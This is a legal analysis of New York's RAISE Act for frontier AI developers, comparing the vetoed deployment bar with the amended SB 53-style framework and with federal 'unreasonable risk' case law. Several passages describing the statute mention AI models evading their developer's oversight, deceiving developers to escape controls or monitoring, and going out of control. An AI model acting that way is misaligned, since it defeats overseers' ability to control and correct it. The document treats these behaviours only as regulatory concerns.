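The attorney general would have needed a different clause to penalize the rival. Developers had to implement a written protocol that described their testing in detail, so a company that promised four months of tests but ran them for two days would have violated section 1421(1)(a). New York's law would then have been harsher than California's, because the attorney general could have sought a penalty even though the model was harmless. If the company had promised only two days, the state would have had to argue that two days of testing could not evaluate the risk at all.

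A company can meet a test of conduct by doing its work properly, and a court can check that work from records. But the test leaves the public exposed to dangers that careful work misses. A test of risk gives developers a reason to keep looking for dangers after they have done what is customary, because a danger they overlook may still count against them. But a company that takes chances with other people's safety faces no consequences under the bar if its model turns out not to pose an unreasonable risk.

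### What the developer knew

Whether the careful developer broke the law depends on whether a court judges the risk by what the developer knew, what it should have known, or what was in fact true of the model.

| Basis for judging the risk | Careful developer, hidden danger | Careless developer, dangerous model | Careless developer, harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer knew | No breach until it learns of the danger | No breach until it learns of the danger | No breach |
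| What it should have known | Breach only if competent testing would have found the danger | Breach if competent testing would have found the danger | No breach |
| What was in fact true | Breach | Breach | No breach |

Bores described the bar as depending on what developers knew. He told The Cognitive Revolution that tobacco companies had to act once they knew smoking caused lung cancer, and that AI companies must act when their own tests predict deaths. In TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025), he summarized the rule as "if their testing shows an unreasonable risk, they can't release that model". MultiState similarly said the bar covers a model that "the developer determines" would create such a risk.

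Section 1421(2) does not mention the developer's knowledge. Reading a knowledge requirement into it would reward developers for not testing their models, since they would then have no results to act on. Legislators mentioned knowledge elsewhere in section 1421. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident started when the developer learned of the incident, or of facts that supported a reasonable belief in one. The ban on false statements covered only those a developer made "knowingly". Courts generally presume that legislators who included a word in one clause but not in another left it out on purpose.

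The same omission could support a much stricter reading, under which only the model's actual abilities matter. California's phrase "if there is an unreasonable risk" suits that reading better than New York's "would create", which calls for a prediction. But a risk is an estimate of what may happen, so it depends on the evidence available at the time. Legislators also wrote "unreasonable" rather than "any". When Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, asked how a company could tell whether its risk was reasonable, Bores referred to the "reasonable person standard", which concerns what a sensible person would have recognized and not just what the company knew.

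The best reading of New York's text is therefore based on what the developer should have known. A court would ask how dangerous the model would have appeared, on the day of deployment, to a competent developer that had tested it properly. In the nerve-agent example, the developer would be in breach if most competent testers would have found the fault-report trick, but not if they would have missed it.

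This brings the bar closer to a duty of care, but the two still differ. The bar depends on what proper tests would have shown, not on whether the developer ran them, so the lucky rival does not violate it. The choice of reading matters more for penalties than for injunctions. Once the developer learns of the graduate student's discovery, continuing to run the model without a fix counts as deploying it with knowledge of the danger. That violates the bar under any reading if the remaining risk is unreasonable.

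### Adding to a danger that already exists

Print B barred deployment that would "create" an unreasonable risk, and in ordinary English, creating a risk means introducing one that did not already exist. The definition of the protocol, by contrast, required it to address misuse that would "increase" the risk of critical harm. A defense lawyer could argue from this difference that the bar covered only new dangers, and so did not apply to a model that could help a poisoner if a chemistry library or a rival's model offered the same help.

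That argument would permit too many dangerous releases. If five companies released equally dangerous models in the same month, each could point to the other four and claim to have created no risk. Under a more sensible reading, the test is whether deploying the model adds an unreasonable amount of danger compared with not deploying it. An increase that is proportionally small can still be very large in absolute terms. Suppose the chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people is 2 percent a year, and a new model raises it to 2.1 percent. The risk grows by only a twentieth, but that adds 10,000 expected deaths a year.

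SB 1047's exclusion for publicly available information dealt with part of this problem. Information from other covered models did not count as publicly available, so a developer could not have excused itself by pointing to a rival's model. The chapter amendment that the New York State Senate later passed has a similar exclusion for information "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", and it also does not count other general-purpose models as a source. Print B had no such exclusion. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, cited California's exclusion to show how the two bills had answered complaints about vagueness, but only SB 1047 had answered them on this point.

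A New York court would probably have reached a similar result by interpreting the word "unreasonable". Repeating a published recipe adds little risk that a careful developer could prevent, but a model that helps a novice work out why the recipe keeps failing gives them guidance they could not get from a library.

### The argument over the bar

The sponsors' general argument was that no company should gain by cutting corners on safety. Bores also argued that the bill let companies "grade their own homework" by writing a protocol and then following it, so reasonableness had to be reviewed to stop a company from setting itself an easy test. When Labenz proposed requiring a plan but enforcing reasonableness less strictly, Bores replied that a company could then publish a one-sentence plan.

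This argument supports a minimum standard for protocols, which the bill already had, since it required protocols to describe "reasonable protections and procedures". The bar was useful in a different case, where a developer had followed a respectable plan but its model was still too dangerous. Mowshowitz stressed that the attorney general could have acted before anyone was hurt, and did not see why anyone would want to release such a model.

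The Reason Foundation complained about the attorney general's discretion and pointed out that legislators had provided no examples, metrics or probability thresholds for "unreasonable risk". It expected state agencies to define the term, perhaps through rulemaking, but print B did not authorize the attorney general to make rules.

That left the meaning to the courts, and Frazier had doubts about them too. He wrote that state judges often have little training in AI, and that later courts might feel bound by mistakes in the first few rulings. He also expected an attorney general with a small staff to avoid well-defended companies and sue the weakest. Salib answered that every regulator has limited resources and every law contains some vague terms, so these objections would apply to almost any statute. His reply is fair on resources, particularly since Bores expected the bill to cover perhaps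 ten companies. It is weaker on precedent, because with so few companies, courts would have few cases in which to correct an early mistake. The legislature could have stepped in, since it can amend a law at any time, as Bores noted.

The lack of a benchmark was a more serious problem. Frazier asked how a developer could show before release that a model with unpredictable abilities posed no unreasonable risk, and predicted ever-longer test reports that might amount to "accountability theatre". The AI Alliance, an association of open-source developers, called the standard "subjective" in its *RAISE Act Campaign*. That is inaccurate, because a court would not have deferred to the attorney general's or the developer's own sense of danger. The more accurate complaint is that developers could not have predicted how a court would rule.

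Salib replied that flexible standards work well when nobody yet knows the best precautions, and that the bill let companies choose the precautions that harmed innovation least. This argument is more convincing for the safeguards clause than for the bar on release. A company can choose between an output filter and tighter access limits, but the law sets how much danger may remain. If the company cannot measure that danger, being free to choose its precautions does not help it determine whether it may release the model.

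A numerical limit would not have solved the problem. Labenz estimated that COVID killed ten million people and calculated that a 1 in 100,000 chance of a similar pandemic means 100 expected deaths, which is the bill's casualty threshold. Legislators could have written that probability into the law, but as Labenz said, nobody can yet assess these models so precisely. A trial would still have depended on competing expert guesses about whether the model exceeded the limit.

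AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* objected to an earlier version of the bill, asking why a model that had passed an independent audit should also have to meet a reasonableness standard. An audit of compliance with the protocol checks whether a developer followed its plan, but the plan itself may be inadequate. Legislators later removed the audit requirement, so the objection no longer applied to the bill, and the bar on release became more important as an outside check.

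Open-source developers had the most to lose from the bill. The AI Alliance told legislative leaders on 10 June that it would act as a "de facto ban" on large open models in New York, because their developers cannot control what other people do with them. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, an industry coalition compared the bill to blaming a carmaker for every accident. That comparison ignores the bill's narrow scope, since the bill covers harms involving a weapon of mass destruction or a crime by a machine acting alone, not ordinary misuse.

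Bores answered that the bill treated open and closed models alike and called for each developer to consider the risk of its own release method. As best he could tell, no product on the market in spring 2025 reached the threshold. But his co-sponsor's press release, on the New York State Senate's website, quoted OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat.

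The same bar would have applied to open and closed models, but a company releasing a model's weights would have needed much more confidence beforehand because it could not recall the copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter the day after someone finds a dangerous flaw. The AI Alliance was right that the bar would have made some open releases unlawful. Those models would have posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, and their developers would have given up most of their means of reducing it.

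## What the amendments agreed at signing put in its place

In December 2025 Governor Hochul sent legislators a draft that crossed out their whole bill and replaced it with wording copied almost unchanged from California's SB 53. She did not propose a narrower ban on deployment or a definition of "unreasonable risk". Legislative leaders won some changes before she signed, but they did not get the deployment ban back. Under the amended law, the developer largely decides how good its safety plan has to be.

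### Ten days in December

Hochul called up the bill on 8 December, which gave her until 19 December to decide, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Her draft changes went out the next day, The American Prospect reported. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* both relied on people who had read the draft. Lapowsky's sources described it as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Route Fifty's sources thought a veto was likely because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law.

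The sponsors had wanted New York to go further than California. Lapowsky also pointed out that a copy of California's SB 53 would be largely redundant, since the big developers already had the same duties under that law. Its main effect would be to let a second attorney general punish them for violations.

One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that Hochul was afraid of Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The fund had launched an advertisement attacking Bores that week. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations influence her decisions, and Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought her campaign $250,000. The guess is weak evidence of her motive. In her signing statement, republished by EIN Presswire as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul praised "a unified benchmark among the country's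 leading tech states". The trade group Tech:NYC had asked for the same thing.

In her approval memorandum, she gave a different reason, the bill's lack of "adequate specificity", and mentioned an agreement on what Davis Wright Tremaine summarizes as "certain clarifications". If vagueness had been the only problem, legislators could have defined "unreasonable risk" or listed factors for courts to consider, as California's legislators did for reasonable care in SB 1047. Removing the duty altogether goes well beyond clarifying it, and the wish to match California explains that change better.

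City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* lists several things legislators recovered. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days in Hochul's draft, and a reasonable belief that one has occurred is enough to start that period. Two wording changes make the safety plan more demanding, and a new state office oversees the law. The final text allows penalties of $3 million for repeat violations, while the draft capped every penalty at $1 million.

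The amendments removed the test based on computing costs as well as the bar on deployment. The test that replaced it is based on revenue, with a threshold of $500 million, so a company with $3 billion from investors and $80 million in sales can train a frontier model without publishing a framework. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that the draft "let China off the hook", partly because it dropped the provision on knowledge distillation. The complaint is only partly true of the final law, which counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. A laboratory inside a large Chinese technology group could still exceed the threshold, though an independent one might not.

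### The repeal, and an audit duty that was not there

Hochul signed the original bill on condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes, as Davis Polk explain. The legislature made those changes in S8828, now chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. Section 2 of New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals article 44-B of the General Business Law, which contained the RAISE Act as passed, and adds a new article with the same number. The new article contains neither the safeguards clause nor the deployment bar from the old one.

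The drafters used the effective dates to keep the old duties from starting. Section 3 of S8828 applied as soon as Hochul signed it and moved the start of the original act to 1 January 2027. The repeal of the old duties and the new article that replaces them take effect that same day.

For practical purposes, the safeguards duty and the deployment bar never took effect. The only possible exception is the week in March 2026 between the end of the original 90 days and Hochul's signature on the amendment. An attorney general who sued over a release in that week would have to argue that a law with a 2027 start date was already in force in 2026. A court would be unlikely to accept this, because the governor and the legislature had agreed the previous December to replace the duties.

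The chapter amendment did not remove an annual independent audit requirement, because the act that Hochul signed did not contain one. A December 2025 legal alert on Mondaq describes such a requirement in detail, and Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* also mentions audit obligations, but both are mistaken. S8828 identifies the signed text as print B, which has no audit duty because legislators had removed it before the June vote. Kilpatrick's alert cites a print number ending in A, which probably explains the error.

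The amendments added a small amount of outside scrutiny instead. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. When it releases a model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

### The framework and the decision to release

Section 1421 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics. Some of these topics follow the steps in deciding whether to release a model. The developer defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses whether its model has reached them, and applies mitigations based on the results. It reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" as part of the decision to deploy the model or use it extensively internally.

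For example, a developer might set its threshold at the point where a model helps a biology graduate produce a pathogen much faster than they could with a search engine. If tests show that a new model has passed that point, the framework might require an output filter and identity checks on customers. Before release, a committee would review whether those measures are adequate. The law requires the developer to describe this process in detail and carry it out, but it does not set the threshold, specify the filter or define "adequacy".

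The remaining topics include securing unreleased weights, responding to incidents, and governance practices that ensure staff follow the framework. The developer must also cover risks from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. "Deploy" now refers only to making a model available to others, so these provisions cover internal use, and the developer must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risks from that use.

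The developer must publish a transparency report at or before each release. A large developer's report must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to fulfill the framework. An attorney general can compare the report with the framework, and both with what the staff did.

The old safety and security protocol had to describe "reasonable protections and procedures", so the attorney general could have challenged a protocol because its protections were too weak. The word "reasonable" does not qualify the mitigations in the frontier AI framework that replaced it. The two documents do cover similar subject matter, and a lawyer named Borgia, quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, sees many similarities between them.

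According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the protocol also had to state its requirements specifically enough that someone could easily tell whether the developer had followed them. The amendments removed that requirement too, although it would have suited a law that holds developers to their own promises. A developer can describe in great detail a process in which senior staff "consider" test results and "take account of" expert advice, and it would be very hard to prove that they hadn't done so.

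Developers can also change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days of any material change. If a model failed a developer's own test, the developer could relax the test, release the model the next day, and not publish the new framework for another four weeks.

The attorney general would have a good answer, because the statute requires the developer to publish and comply with the same framework. Until the company publishes the relaxed test, the stricter version on its website arguably binds it. The transparency report would be due by Wednesday in any case, and it could be misleading if the company concealed the failed test. A company that published the new framework before the release would be much safer, even if its reason for relaxing the test was weak.

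### How New York's text differs from California's

The two states have nearly the same requirements for frameworks and transparency reports, and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster describes them as identical, which overlooks the wording that New York's legislators negotiated.

| | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
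| Test for the heaviest duties | More than $100 million spent on training computation | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Written plan | Describes "reasonable protections and procedures" | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
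| Whistleblower protections | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The change from California's "approaches" to New York's "handles" could matter. A developer can explain its approach to outside assessment by saying that it prefers to do without, but it is harder to describe in detail how it handles "using third parties" if it uses none. An attorney general could therefore argue that New York's wording assumes the developer does each thing on the list. California's wording supports that argument less well. The developer would reply that the statute requires a description, and that "we use none, for these reasons" is a description.

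The faster deadline is also of limited use because few events count as critical safety incidents. Unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights but had not yet used them, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

A developer must report one kind of event before anyone is hurt: a model deceiving the developer to escape its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lapowsky's statement that the new language required disclosure only after harm had occurred is therefore slightly too broad, at least for the text New York adopted. But the act as passed would also have required developers to report other evidence of increased danger, so an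 attorney general would have learned of more failed safeguards before they caused a disaster.

### Where reasonableness survives

The legislature kept some of the language about care in its findings, the introductory statements that explain why it acted. One finding is that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks unless companies develop it with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". Another is that collective safety will depend partly on frontier developers taking "due care", in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks.

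This finding resembles ordinary negligence law, in which greater danger calls for greater care. But the attorney general cannot sue a company for violating a finding. The legislature said it intended to create more transparency, and it described due care as something else that safety depends on. The finding might be more useful to an injured person in a negligence case, whose lawyer could cite it as the legislature's view that developers should take care in proportion to the danger.

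The definition of catastrophic risk sets a weaker test, that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Courts usually ask what a sensible person could have foreseen, so a developer could not avoid the definition by refusing to look for risks. "Material" excludes trivial or fanciful dangers. Neither word requires weighing the cost of a safeguard against the benefits of the model, so a risk can be foreseeable and material even if it is reasonable to accept. The definition determines which dangers the framework must address but does not limit how much danger may remain.

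That range of dangers is in some ways wider than the earlier text's definition of critical harm. It covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, rather than at least 100, and adds cases in which a model evades its developer's or user's control or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. It is narrower in that the harm must come from a single incident, and the only crimes that count when a model acts alone are murder, assault, extortion and theft.

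Reasonableness has its clearest legal effect in the rules on false statements. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Section 1421(4)(b) exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

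To use the exception, a developer must have acted both reasonably and in good faith. Suppose a chief executive announces that a model's filters stop nearly all requests for help with nerve agents, and sincerely believes it. If a report on her desk shows that the filters miss a third of them, she acted in good faith but probably not reasonably. A court would have to examine how well the filters worked, what the company knew and whether it should have checked. The same questions would arise in a dispute over reasonable care, but here they concern what the company said about its filters. If it had released the same filters and said nothing misleading about them, this provision would not apply.

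### Penalties, other law and new rules

Section 1427 lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty if a large developer fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document", makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. Companies below the revenue threshold also have to publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the section provides no penalty if they do not.

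The new article also omits the court orders available under the act as passed, which were the remedy large companies had most reason to fear. The attorney general can recover money under section 1427 but would need authority from another law to seek an injunction.

Because section 1424 preserves other law, following a published framework does not give a developer a safe harbor. In a negligence suit, an injured person could argue that the framework was careless from the start. Section 1427(3) allows a large developer to argue in response that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

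The amended act keeps one prohibition on operating a frontier model. Under section 1428, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate one in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its assessed share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not have to include information about safeguards. After notice and a hearing, the state office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement. The financial services department can itself impose penalties only over these filings and unpaid assessments, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes its enforcement authority as broad. The attorney general is responsible for bringing suits over the framework.

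The office has wider power to make rules. Section 1429 authorizes regulations to implement the article "as needed", expressly including further reporting and publication requirements, such as sending frameworks to the office. The office could probably require developers to disclose how often each filter failed in testing. A rule that a filter must stop 99 percent of dangerous requests would be much harder to defend, because it would set a safety standard that the legislature chose not to include.

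New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions adopted by a state health council in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). Legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on them, and the court held that the council had gone beyond its role by making the policy choice itself. A developer challenging a minimum standard for filters could rely on this decision and add that the legislature had passed a standard for safeguards and then repealed it.

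### A weak framework, honestly followed

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue publishes a framework that covers all ten topics in detail. Under the framework, the developer will send a new model 200 requests for help with biological weapons and consider its mitigations adequate if the model refuses at least 160. The head of product will make the final decision. The model refuses 166 and helps with the other 34. The developer publishes these figures and releases the model, although its competitors spend months having biologists try to defeat their safeguards.

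Under the act as passed, the attorney general could have argued that the safeguards were not appropriate and that the model posed an unreasonable risk. If the 34 answers contained serious help that people could not easily find elsewhere, she would have had a strong case.

The developer has followed its framework and reported the results honestly, so under the amended act the attorney general would have to argue that the framework itself is not a "compliant document". The act requires the developer to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations", and she could argue that a process which accepts 34 dangerous answers does not review adequacy in any ordinary sense. New York's requirement that the developer describe how it "handles" the topic would help her a little.

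A court would probably reject that argument. The statute does not say what the mitigations must be adequate to achieve, and the developer has disclosed the measure it used. The legislature also replaced a text that expressly required appropriate safeguards, so a judge would hesitate to infer the same requirement from a single noun in a list of topics. The argument would have a better chance against a framework under which every model passed regardless of its test results, because a court could more easily find that it described no review at all.

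The developer faces more legal risk if it praises its safeguards. If it had written that its model "does not provide meaningful help with biological weapons", the attorney general could use the 34 answers to show that the statement was misleading. The developer would then have to rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Its lawyers would therefore advise it to publish the numbers without describing how good the safeguards are.

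The amended act does not require developers to include a warning in their safety plans, although City & State understood the agreement to replace the ban on unsafe releases with one. It does require a large developer to summarize its risk assessments and their results in its transparency report. Publicity may have an effect, since customers, insurers and journalists can compare 166 refusals with a competitor's 199. But if they do not react, the state has little power under the act to make the developer improve its safeguards before someone is hurt.

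### The new office in late 2026

Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). Department employees who already knew technology regulation and cybersecurity began the office's work before its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, joined in September. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the office planned to add more staff over the following weeks and months.

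Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November and that large developers must register by 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the department's guidance calls for summaries of internal-use risk assessments within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The guidance covers when and how developers file, but not how strong a safeguard should be.

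A new research center at Binghamton University may supply more of that information. Hochul announced the center with $55 million in donations and capital. It will test AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the center can study only what companies make public, which excludes unreleased models. If its researchers found that a released model's filter was easy to defeat, that would not itself put the developer in breach, but it could show that the developer's public description of the filter was misleading.

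The state may still regulate safeguards directly. Hochul said in September that New York could require an AI "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes this as an emergency mechanism to isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control. California's SB 1047 would have required something similar. Requiring a specific mechanism would also address Hochul's complaint about specificity better than a general standard could. From 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

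### The threat of federal preemption

President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation while Hochul was negotiating with the legislature. Route Fifty reported that his administration could use the order to challenge the RAISE Act, and Government Technology reported that states that do not comply risk losing federal broadband funding.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Federal preemption generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized, and a Republican attempt to legislate on state AI rules had failed earlier in 2025. In April 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* still described New York's law as "in tension with" the federal administration's efforts to promote a federal statute. In September Hochul complained that Republican leaders in Congress had left town early, and her administration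 opened the portal two months later.

Without a federal statute, opponents would need a constitutional argument, for instance that New York's law burdens interstate commerce too heavily. The change from safeguards to disclosure may also have made a free-speech challenge easier. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they moderate certain kinds of content. That ruling does not bind courts in New York, and a test of whether a model helps people make nerve agents is more factual than a policy on hate speech. Still, a law that forbade dangerous releases without requiring companies to publish anything would have been less open to a free-speech challenge.

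Under S8828, DIGIT may accept a federal law or guidance document as a substitute for New York's incident reports if its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent. The substitution covers only incident reports, so a developer would still need a framework. If Congress preempted state rules on frontier models, section 1424 could not protect the RAISE Act, because a state cannot exempt its own law from a federal statute. The wording of the preemption would determine whether injured people could still bring negligence claims.

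## How courts have read "unreasonable risk" in older safety statutes

New York's legislators left "unreasonable risk" undefined, but Congress had already used the phrase in laws on car safety in 1966, consumer products in 1972 and toxic chemicals in 1976. Federal rulings on those laws would not bind a New York court interpreting a New York statute. Still, a judge with no local precedent would probably read them, and lawyers on both sides would find support in them.

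### Lawn mowers, pool slides and foam insulation

In the late 1970s, the blades of walk-behind power mowers injured about 77,000 people a year in the United States, and about 9,900 of them lost at least one finger or toe. In 1979 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, issued a safety standard that required the blade to stop within three seconds of the user letting go of the handle. The standard also required that a foot-shaped probe not be able to reach the blade from the rear or through the discharge chute, where the cut grass comes out. Manufacturers challenged the standard in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, which ruled on it in *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980).

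Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, every requirement had to be "reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury". One court applied a balancing test that it compared to the one in tort law. It asked whether the severity and likelihood of the injury together outweighed the burden on manufacturers and consumers. On this reading, whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on the cost of preventing it. For example, a risk that would be reasonable if only a ban could prevent most of it might be unreasonable if a $4 shield could.

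The agency expected the standard to cost a mower's owner $4.40 a year and save $5.30 a year in injury costs, not counting pain and suffering. The court accepted that 90-cent gain and upheld nearly all of the standard.

The court struck down only the foot probe requirement at the discharge chute. In a study of 36 foot injuries, one had happened there, and the sample was not random. The industry's voluntary standard called for the same probe, but the court held that this did not prove a need for it. Quoting an earlier decision about matchbooks, the court required the agency to show "a real, and not a speculative, risk."

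The court required less evidence for a rule that mower shields must be strong. Investigators who examined 102 blade injuries had found only two at the rear of a mower with a broken or missing shield. Because the agency had already justified requiring shields, the court did not also require it to count the people hurt by weak ones. This reasoning applies well to frontier models. A state that has shown why a model needs an output filter should not also have to identify people harmed by filters that were too easy to switch off.

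The Fifth Circuit wrote that even a very remote possibility of an extremely severe injury could be an unreasonable risk if a safety rule would reduce it effectively without making the product much more expensive or less useful. It gave the example of *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. CPSC* (1978), which concerned swimmers paralyzed by going headfirst down pool slides. The chance of that injury was one in ten million, lower than the average person's chance of dying from a lightning strike. The court did not consider losing a toe severe enough for a remote chance of it to count.

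The agency still lost that case because it had not tested whether swimmers would heed the warning signs it wanted on the slides, or whether the signs would frighten off buyers. The severity of an injury could justify regulating a rare risk, but the agency needed stronger evidence that its remedy worked.

In *Gulf South Insulation* (1983), the Fifth Circuit ruled against a ban on foam insulation containing formaldehyde because the evidence of danger was weak. The agency had found an unreasonable risk of cancer and irritation but, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1983), had not quantified the risk at the formaldehyde levels the foam actually produced. A developer could similarly object to a test in which expert biologists question a model for weeks with its filters turned off, because no customer would use the model that way.

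### The asbestos ban

In 1989, after ten years of preparation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban almost all products containing asbestos, which causes lung cancer. The agency expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting future benefits, at a cost of roughly $450 million to $800 million. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban.

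The judges again treated cost as part of the finding of unreasonable risk, then reviewed the agency's figures product by product. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. Banning asbestos shingles would cost at least $23 million and save a third of a statistical life. The court remarked that, over the same thirteen years, swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

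The EPA replied that it had not counted the lives the ban would save after those thirteen years. The Fifth Circuit accepted that unquantified benefits may decide a close case but said they could not be a "trump card". This part of the ruling would worry an attorney general most, since almost all the benefit of a model's safeguards against mass casualties is hard to quantify.

The agency had also compared a total ban only with no further regulation, without working out what labels or stricter workplace controls would achieve. It had refused to assess the dangers of substitutes as well. Because of that refusal, the court rejected even the agency's best-supported measure, a ban on asbestos brakes that would have saved more than 102 lives at a fairly low cost. There was credible evidence that cars designed for asbestos brakes would stop less well without them, and that the extra crashes might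 kill more people than the asbestos.

Much of this depended on a clause in the Act that required the EPA to use the "least burdensome requirements" that would give adequate protection, so a ban needed the strongest justification. Print B of New York's RAISE Act had no such clause. A developer could have cited the court's balancing of costs and benefits, but not a duty to try every milder measure first.

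One part of the ruling would have helped the state. The court let the EPA ban future uses of asbestos, including in products not yet invented, even though no one could calculate the costs and benefits. It relied on the words "will present" an unreasonable risk, which refer to the future much as New York's "would create" does.

Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the Act a dead letter after 1991, and the EPA did not seek to ban another chemical under the old wording. Congress changed that wording in 2016 with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". It considers cost only when choosing restrictions, which no longer have to be the least burdensome. *The EPA's March to Ban Asbestos* reports that a draft evaluation in March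 2020 again found an unreasonable risk to workers from chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos. Four years later, the agency banned the remaining uses.

The state could cite the amendment to show that "unreasonable risk" can exclude cost. The developer would answer that Congress had to exclude cost expressly, and that New York's legislators, writing nine years later, did not. The state's best reply is that Congress had separately told both agencies to consider economic effects, while print B contained no such instruction. The developer still has the better argument, because in 1972 a House committee had explained the phrase itself as a balance between a product's danger and its usefulness, cost and availability.

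### Truck wheels and Cadillac steering

The 1966 car safety law required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects, and it defined safety as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents". If a manufacturer refused, the government had to sue. A federal trial judge then decided the question afresh, with the burden of proof on the government. This procedure resembles an attorney general's suit much more than a challenge to an agency's rule does.

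In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the D.C. Circuit held that a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures in normal operation", including failures from foreseeable abuse by owners. General Motors (GM) had fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of wheel that sometimes broke. The government collected statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, and GM blamed people who overloaded their trucks with campers. The court sent the case back so that GM could try to prove that the overloading was unforeseeable. A trial court later explained in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) that "significant" meant any number that was not trivial.

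The 1975 case was mainly about the meaning of "defect", because nobody disputed that a broken wheel was dangerous. In a later case about carburetors, the D.C. Circuit recalled that the 1975 judges had called for a "commonsense" approach to deciding what was "unreasonable".

The D.C. Circuit directly addressed the word "unreasonable" in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977). The pitman arm, a metal part in the steering system, could snap on 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs and leave the driver unable to steer. GM argued that this happened only at low speeds. Its expert predicted that failures in the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road would cause two injuries over the cars' remaining life, with less than a 1 percent chance of a death.

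The trial judge found for GM, but the appeals court reversed in a very short unsigned opinion. GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these cars as for neighboring model years, arms had failed while people were driving, and a driver loses control when the arm fails. The majority found these facts enough to show an unreasonable risk. It did not weigh the cost of notifying owners or discuss the expert's forecast.

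Judge Harold Leventhal, who dissented in part, would have balanced safety against economic cost and presumed that a systematic failure in a vital part was an unreasonable risk unless the manufacturer rebutted this with good data. GM's data did not satisfy him, because the company had relied on a lack of complaints when it could have asked its dealers and customers. His approach is not precedent, but it would fit frontier developers well because they hold the usage logs and test results.

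The Cadillac ruling looks far stricter than the asbestos ruling, probably in part because the remedies differed. The government had ordered GM to send letters to car owners, while in the asbestos case the EPA wanted to shut down a trade. Judges can more readily find a risk unreasonable if the finding leads only to a warning. Under print B, the same finding would have made release unlawful, so courts would have had good reason to consider cost first.

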